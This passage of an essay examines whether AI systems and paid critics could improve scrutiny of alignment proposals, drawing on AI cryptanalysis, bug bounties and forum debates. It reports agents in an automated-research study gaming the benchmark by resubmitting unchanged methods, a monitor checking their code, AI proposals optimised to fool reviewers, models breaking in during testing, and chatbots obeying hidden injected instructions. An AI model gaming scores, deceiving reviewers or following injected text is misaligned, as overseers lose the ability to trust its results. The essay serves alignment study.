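One planned tool would look for mistakes in a paper before it reaches reviewers. It would flag problems that an editor can confirm quickly by reading a quoted paragraph or two and an explanation of what is wrong. If the tool proves accurate, the journal might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically. The editors also want to use language models to suggest reviewers, because a bad suggestion does little harm and a model may name somebody in a neighbouring field whom the editors have never met.

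Reviewers receive an AI report after filing their own, so that they don't simply adopt the AI system's opinions. This fits the AAAI results, since an AI report could point out technical errors that a human had missed while leaving the judgement of importance to the human. The reports may come from a specialised service, at about $30 a paper.

In the longer term, the editors are interested in a proposal by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xu to use an AI system as arbitrator. Authors and reviewers would each try to convince it instead of each other. The argument is that following a dispute is easier than writing a review from scratch. AI safety via debate relies on a similar argument, but here the AI system would be the judge. The editors think arbitration would work better for factual disputes than for arguments about importance, and they could check the arbitrator's work closely because the journal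 will handle few papers.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

An AI system that could do alignment research might also be able to criticise it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The study covered ten kinds of failure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

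Five agents worked on each failure, with up to 48 hours to try one method after another. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. They combined the three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

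Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The 30 resulting ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and used Anthropic's model. An earlier version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which makes it a fairer description.

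The agents proposed methods rather than criticising other people's. They produced 1,601 methods, about 22 for every agenda in Arb Research's review, and somebody has to decide which to trust. AI systems that do research could therefore make the shortage of critics worse. This project coped because benchmarks largely took the place of critics, as linear probes did for sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and many alignment proposals, including debate, are hard to check.

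The project did use AI systems as critics in one way. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before the code ran and compared it with the agent's written description. A later check flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. That count excludes any cheating the check missed.

### Papers that their judges rejected

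Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a harder kind of task. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

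The agents managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The original authors knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they also found faults that are hard to attribute to taste. One said the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal could work. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so the result could soon be out of date.

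During the project the agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, such as one paper's study of hand-picked traits. But the AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

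Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fair test would mix sound papers with flawed ones, as Taylor and colleagues mixed decoys with sandbaggers.

None of these experiments asked an AI system to find an unknown flaw in an alignment proposal. Finding one may take more than careful reading. Barnes and Christiano, for example, learned how serious a problem obfuscated arguments were by running debates between people.

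### AI systems as cryptanalysts

In cryptanalysis, AI systems have already found flaws that human experts had missed. The best example is the attack that led HAWK's designers to withdraw it from NIST's signature contest in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. Its human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly acted as project manager.

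The model built on work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, two Dutch cryptographers, who had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make the secret key much easier to recover (The Hacker News, 2026). The model found such a symmetry. Van Gent believes that only one modest step had been missing (Leiden University, 2026), but nobody had publicly taken it in the three years the scheme had been open to attack. A separate team also used GPT-5.6 to help attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

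Anyone with a large server can check the most important part of the claim. Anthropic's attack recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 processor cores, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. The effect on the full-size versions still has to be calculated, but cryptographers already had methods for this.

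The same model also improved the best known attack on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack needs about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it, and checking it means following the argument. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that researchers spent weeks validating the model's findings.

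*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests AI systems on a larger scale, with 191 tasks taken mostly from NIST competitions. The AI system submits a program that attacks the scheme, and a separate program that holds the secrets checks whether the attack works. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical break. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, but the models also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break.

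The models also found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme submitted to NIST's post-quantum contest. A mistake in a proof does not necessarily make the scheme insecure, but it removes a reason to trust it. This finding is the most relevant to alignment because some alignment proposals, such as prover-estimator debate, also rest on theorems. Software such as Lean can check a proof step by step if someone first writes it in a formal language. The workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) note that the tools for some standard kinds of cryptographic proof are still developing.

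In November 2026, Anthropic published a finding that is much harder to check. Its unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for attacking the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. It would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits told The Wall Street Journal that such results are hard to verify because "you can't just use a machine and check it."

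Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers before publishing, and three independent researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. A group of cryptographers also published an initial assessment within hours. They agreed that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known ones, but they expect somebody to improve it soon. Cryptographers can compare how much computation an attack needs with what known attacks need, even when nobody can run it.

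The table compares how people can check different kinds of findings.

| Finding | How to check it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Key recovery for HAWK-256 | Run the attack on a published test key | Under four hours on one large server |
| Faster attack on seven-round AES | Follow the argument | Weeks of researchers' time |
| Mistake in KINDI's proof | Examine the faulty step | A specialist |
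| Quantum algorithm for lattices | Follow the proof | Several specialists, since no machine can run it |
| Hidden behaviour in an AuditBench model | Compare the guess with the planted behaviour | Almost nothing, because the researchers planted it |
| Fault in a research paper | Ask experts whether it is real and how much it matters | Days of an expert's time |
| Flaw in debate with human judges | Run an experiment | Several hundred participants and an agreed standard |

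AI systems will probably add most to the supply of critics where checking takes little effort, because a system can then try thousands of ideas without wasting people's time on bad ones. But if a person has to assess every objection, a system that produces hundreds of plausible ones could use up the time of the few people able to judge them. Some of the AAAI respondents already complained about nitpicking and long-windedness.

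The best AI critics may also be unavailable to outsiders. Academics can't use Anthropic's unreleased models to attack other schemes, and Anthropic decides which targets are worth $100,000. Anthropic has good reason to choose famous targets, since a successful attack advertises its models. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only that would increase trust in it.

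AI companies could also help to provide the record of failed attacks that Bernstein complained was missing. A company that uses an AI system to attack a cipher can log the system's running time and cost whether or not it finds anything. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, experts' comments on the lattice papers suggest that AI companies will need to share what they tried, what resisted and how much effort each attempt took. The time and cost of the HAWK attack are public, but the same figures for schemes that the models failed to break would be more useful for deciding which schemes to trust.

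## Arguments over whether more critics would improve alignment work

AI systems can make it easier to search for flaws, but a critic also has to find one, convince others that it is real, and benefit from doing so. A simple formula shows how these conditions depend on one another.

### A critic's choice

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to spend a few weeks looking for a flaw in somebody else's work. Let p be the chance that she finds one, a the chance that other people accept it as a flaw, R what an accepted flaw is worth to her in pay and reputation, and C what the search costs her in time and access. Her expected reward is

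p × a × R − C.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance others accept it | Worth of an accepted flaw | Cost of the search | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 20% | 95% | $100,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Cipher, credit doubled | 20% | 95% | $200,000 | $15,000 | $23,000 |
| Alignment proposal | 40% | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | −$16,000 |
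| Alignment, credit doubled | 40% | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | −$12,000 |
| Alignment, acceptance raised | 40% | 50% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Alignment, both raised | 40% | 50% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The alignment critic is twice as likely as the cipher critic to find a flaw, because fewer people have looked, but she still expects to lose money. Doubling the credit is worth $19,000 to the cipher critic and $4,000 to her. If nothing else changed, an accepted flaw would have to be worth $500,000 for her to break even, ten times the largest SIKE prize.

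The conclusion depends on the assumption that people accept 10% of sound criticisms of alignment proposals, and nobody has measured that share. If people accepted most sound criticisms, paying critics would work about as well as it does for ciphers. Proposers could raise the share by saying in advance what result would count as failure.

Unlike a prize, a salary covers part of C whether or not the critic finds anything. In the example, $16,000 towards her time would bring her to break-even. A funder could instead add $400,000 to the prize and would pay it one time in 25, so the average cost would be the same. But most people would prefer the salary to a 4% chance of the prize. The salary would not make anybody accept her findings. She would still find a flaw in two searches out of five, and other people would still dismiss nine of every ten flaws she found.

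The formula may also explain why so much criticism of alignment work appears in short forum posts. An objection that takes an afternoon to write might cost $300. If it has an 80% chance of being plausible and a 25% chance of being accepted, and acceptance is worth $2,000 in reputation, the writer gains $100 on average.

For ciphers, AI systems are already lowering C. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack on HAWK extended well-known tools and applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics. If he is right, cryptanalysts had lacked the working time to find the attack, which fits Bernstein's view that expert time limits public cryptanalysis. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green adds that the timing could hardly be better, since the world is now moving to new public-key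 algorithms.

Lukasz Olejnik describes a similar way of working, which he calls AI grinding. The AI system aggressively produces hypotheses, most of which turn out to be wrong, and the researchers trust none of them. He finds the work goes fastest when researchers can verify the results. If AI systems cut the alignment critic's cost from $20,000 to $2,000, she would expect to gain $2,000 even at 10% acceptance, but most of the flaws she found would still change nothing.

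### What bug bounties show

Software companies have tested part of this formula on a large scale through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws in the companies' software. A company can usually reproduce a reported flaw, so getting it accepted is much less of a problem, and researchers can study how the number of participants and the size of the rewards affect what gets found.

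*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many organisations. The title turns a saying by Eric Raymond, a writer on open-source software, into a question. The paper found that the number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so doubling the researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs.

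Individual researchers quickly ran out of bugs to find. Maillart and colleagues defined the expected payoff of a researcher's kth bug as the chance of reaching it times the total reward collected by then. This is the critic's formula without the acceptance and cost terms. They left out the cost of searching because they could not measure it reliably from their data. Within one programme, the total reward grew as k^1.40 while the chance fell as k^−1.85. By the tenth bug, the total reward was about 25 times as large as at the first, but the chance was about 70 times smaller, so the expected payoff had fallen to roughly a third.

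Researchers did better by moving between programmes. Across all programmes, their expected payoff rose by about half between the first bug and the tenth. They tended to move when a new programme opened. In a typical programme, the rate of finds fell after launch, roughly as time to the power −0.4. In the simplest of four statistical models, each new programme launched in a month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Cryptanalysts may behave similarly when a contest announces which schemes remain.

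Pay mattered too, though less clearly. In three of the four models, programmes with higher average bounties received significantly more reports. The fourth controlled for each programme's fixed characteristics, and it could not give a useful estimate of the effect of pay because Maillart and colleagues had treated the average bounty as fixed. Generous programmes may also receive more reports because their companies have more software to attack. The best evidence would come from programmes that changed their rewards while everything else stayed the same.

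The authors also considered what a company could gain by raising rewards as bugs became harder to find. To keep one researcher interested in one programme, the total payout would have to grow even faster than it already did, and they doubted this was sustainable. More money would have no effect if the researcher had run out of ideas. The authors thought each newcomer brings a different mix of skills, so companies should focus on recruiting new people rather than on keeping those who have done well. They criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to pick a permanent security team, because people who did not expect a job might stop taking part.

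This is an argument for paying many people to spend a few weeks each criticizing alignment proposals, rather than relying on a small team of full-time critics. But the data come from rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing, as with failed attacks on ciphers. Software with many bugs may also attract many researchers, which would produce the same correlation even if the extra people didn't help. And a large program can contain thousands of separate bugs, whereas a proposal such as debate has a few central claims, which a critic may need months to understand well enough to attack.

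These programmes tested pay and the number of critics under conditions where a flaw is easy to confirm. Alignment would need a comparable experiment that varies how readily a flaw is accepted. One group of critics could work on proposals whose authors had agreed in advance what would count as failure, and another on proposals with no such agreement.

### Whether judging a proposal is easier than designing one

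Adding critics helps only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones, and alignment researchers disagree about how hard that is. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable enough to speed up alignment research and using it to work on aligning more capable systems. He argued that evaluating work is often easier than producing it, and said he found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one.

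Commenters on the forum version, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, disputed this at length. One who works on the theory of agents objected that rewarding a system for proposals that look good to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. A researcher from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that it depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise far more good work than they can produce, and he thought alignment was somewhere in the middle. The objector answered that those fields are easy to judge because they have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks. The ARC researcher thought people could also recognise a good definition more easily than invent one.

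Another commenter tried to put numbers on the problem. He supposed that, of all possible 10,000-bit documents (about 200 words each), 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals and 2^100 are correct. A system that produced promising documents at random would then be right once in 2^100 tries. More time to think would help, but he guessed that 2^250 proposals might survive a day of study by an expert and 2^150 might survive five years. That would still leave about a quadrillion (10^15) convincing proposals for every correct one.

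The ARC researcher objected that this argument applies equally to people. It would imply that nearly all persuasive human writing about alignment is wrong, however clever the writer, which he thought was only partly true. He preferred to imagine delegating the work to capable people with no conscience. The theorist answered that people can examine the reasoning that led to their proposals and can often show it to readers who know what to look for, while it might be easier for an AI system to invent a convincing line of reasoning than to follow one.

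The comparison with ciphers came up after Leike argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, nobody will be able to convince others to adopt a good one. A commenter replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. The ARC researcher answered that there was "basically no question that recognizing good cryptosystems is easier than generating them", and that recognising an attack is easier than finding one.

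In reply, the commenter asked how much time people had spent learning to recognise good ciphers, including discovering the attacks a designer has to worry about, compared with the time spent designing AES. He guessed that the design had taken about a tenth as much. He added that nobody knows how to prove AES secure, so people still can't fully recognise a good cipher, and that finding one would be trivial if they could.

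The two sides are partly measuring different things. Cryptographers can apply what they learn about how ciphers fail to every cipher they examine. Suppose, for illustration, that this learning took 100 person-years and that each design takes 10. The learning took ten times as much effort as designing a single cipher, but spread over 50 ciphers it comes to two person-years each, or a fifth of the design effort. The commenter can therefore be right about the total effort while the ARC researcher is right about the effort for the next cipher. Nobody has counted the hours, so the estimate of a tenth is a guess, but it could be checked roughly from the literature.

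Alignment researchers have done much less of this shared groundwork. Few of their techniques for criticising one proposal work on another, and reusable techniques may be the most valuable thing additional critics could produce. The commenter himself thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was a better comparison, which would make it much harder for the shared groundwork to be worth the effort.

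The ARC researcher accepted that fooling the judge is easier than doing good work in a short evaluation. But he expected that in a long one, with critics as well informed as the author, "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", depending on the kind of work. The record of the post-quantum contest fits this fairly well, since two more years of attacks exposed most of the known weak schemes that had survived the first round. But the flaws in those schemes were honest mistakes. One participant in the thread pointed out that proposals from an AI system trained to win approval might have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe, which is unlikely for people's proposals.

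Obfuscated arguments are a harder case for the optimistic view, because more time may not help even a well-informed opponent find the mistake. The ARC researcher's qualification about the kind of work is therefore important. Whether most alignment proposals resemble ciphers or obfuscated arguments is an empirical question.

Leike separated two versions of his claim. In the strong version, people working unaided would never accept a bad proposal, though they might reject some good ones. He thought this was unlikely. In the weaker version, people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at writing them, and he was generally optimistic about that.

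*Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay, divides the work by how people can check it. It is most hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal methods can test, and proposes using the results to help with the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research. If that works, human critics will be needed most for the conceptual part, where their objections are also hardest to confirm. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares using AI systems for alignment research to hiring people, where one risk is taking on someone whose work looks good only because the employer judges it badly. He considers the risks more severe with AI systems, but does not think they change the general approach.

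An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could write a set of alignment proposals, plant a known flaw in half of them, and give reviewers an hour, a week or a month, some with an informed opponent and some without. If reviewers with plenty of time and an opponent rarely approved a flawed proposal, the ARC researcher's claim would look much stronger. The AAAI researchers did something similar when they inserted errors into accepted papers. The proposed experiment could not show how reviewers would handle kinds of flaws nobody has thought of yet, which worry the pessimists most.

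### Whether alignment researchers attack their own proposals

If researchers already try hard to break their own proposals, extra critics have less to add. In a forum discussion in late 2021, one participant complained that people kept "rolling their own crypto", designing new alignment schemes and then asking Eliezer Yudkowsky to find the flaw. He wanted them to look for the flaws themselves and learn from each failure that the next scheme would probably fail too.

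Another researcher objected that he did not work this way. He tried to break his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of them, and usually didn't ask for Yudkowsky's opinion because he did not expect it to be useful. He expected the same was true of others, including Christiano. The original complainant apologised for his wording. He still thought that Yudkowsky was right about many specific problems, and that wrongly trusting a scheme would be so harmful that even an unlikely flaw was worth investigating. But he called ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge a great example of people breaking their own proposals, and said he would like to see a graph of people's optimism about it over time.

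Nobody seems to have graphed proposers' optimism against the number of counterexamples they published, which would have been useful evidence. If their optimism stayed constant as they published one counterexample after another, their self-criticism was probably not affecting their beliefs very much. Arb Research's review shows that some researchers publish criticism of their own agendas, but not how hard they look for flaws.

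The same discussion shows why a critic and a proposer may not agree that a flaw exists. Adam Shimi, who had organised reviews of Alignment Forum posts earlier that year, complained that Yudkowsky dismissed other people's work without giving much detail. A participant compared Yudkowsky to someone who is worried about ageing and keeps hearing proposals for cancer radiotherapy from people who say they agree with him. The participant argued that telling them radiotherapy doesn't cure ageing doesn't refute their proposals if they think cancer is the problem. Shimi replied that he saw more disagreement about how well the methods work than about how hard the problem is.

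Experiments on current methods would resolve much of the dispute if Shimi was right. But if the other participant was right, critics first have to persuade people about the problem, and better experiments will not make anyone more likely to accept their criticism. Someone in the discussion suggested that the core staff of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, spend an hour a month attacking a hard alignment problem, pay somebody to transcribe the session, and publish the failures along with the reasoning. That would have taken little time or money and given other researchers something more specific to answer than a general verdict.

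### Whether a critic has to demonstrate the flaw

People who recommend the habits of cryptographers to alignment researchers usually mean more than peer review. *AI safety mindset* compares the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI system from working against its designers to the difficulty of designing a cipher against an intelligent attacker. It borrows Schneier's story about a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He suggested painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises anyone who wants to show competence in alignment to begin by exposing "technically demonstrable flaws" in existing solutions.

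A commenter there replied that this fits the design of ciphers but not the rest of modern cryptography, and is at best debatable for alignment. Usually the most anyone can say for a cipher is that nobody has broken it. In most other areas, including alignment, he thought researchers could say much more. Prover-estimator debate partly supports his view, since its designers proved a theorem about it. But theorems also need critics, as the mistakes in that theorem and in KINDI's security proof show.

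A commenter on *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a post that its author has since marked as a version he does not endorse, raised a more hostile objection. He argued that computer security gives credit only to people who demonstrate a failure, preferably in a real product, and that hardly any of the failures alignment researchers warn about had been demonstrated. His example was a part of a neural network that develops its own goal and resists further training. One person had produced this in a very small system, but the effect faded when somebody else tried a more realistic version. The commenter thought the first result, which supported the worry, had attracted far more readers.

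He also pointed to a bias in the rewards, drawing on a post by a writer called lc. An expert who correctly calls a danger unimportant gets little credit, because people later think the answer was obvious. People also forget a false warning within three years. Experts therefore benefit from listing everything that could go wrong and taking credit for the items that come true. The critic's formula also has no penalty for false alarms. If C is small and mistakes carry no penalty, more critics will produce more warnings but may not find more flaws.

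His opponents replied that current systems are safe because they are weak, and that a single failed assumption in a powerful system could do great harm. They also listed demonstrated failures, such as programs that play Go better than any human but lose to simple tricks, and chatbots that follow instructions hidden in the text they read. The objector did not count most of these as alignment failures. He added that a single changed bit can crash an ordinary program, while a neural network works almost as well after losing some of its weights, so intuitions from computer security transfer badly. Another commenter said this comparison had nothing to do with the habit Schneier described of thinking about how things can be made to fail.

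Since then, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing have demonstrated failures in real systems, even by a strict standard, but they do not show which alignment proposal, if any, was at fault. Whether the failures will get worse as systems become more capable is also an empirical question, but people who wait for a demonstration may get it from a dangerous system.

The objector's account of security is also too narrow. Cryptanalysts accept attacks that nobody can run as real results, because they agree on how to count the operations. Even in ordinary software, some people treat an undemonstrated danger as serious. Vadim Fomin quotes a passage about an input that crashes an operating system. In the passage, an ordinary worrier waits for proof that an attacker could use the crash to steal data, while somebody with a security mindset concludes that the designers were wrong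 about their own system, since it was not supposed to crash. A friend of Fomin's who uses OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, did not think this was a good description.

An alignment critic could apply the same test without demonstrating a catastrophe. If the designers of debate predicted that an honest debater should nearly always win on a certain kind of question, a critic could refute them by finding one set of such questions on which liars often won. The designers would have to state the prediction first. To discourage false alarms, critics could also publish what they expect to go wrong and by when, so that readers could later count the mistaken warnings.
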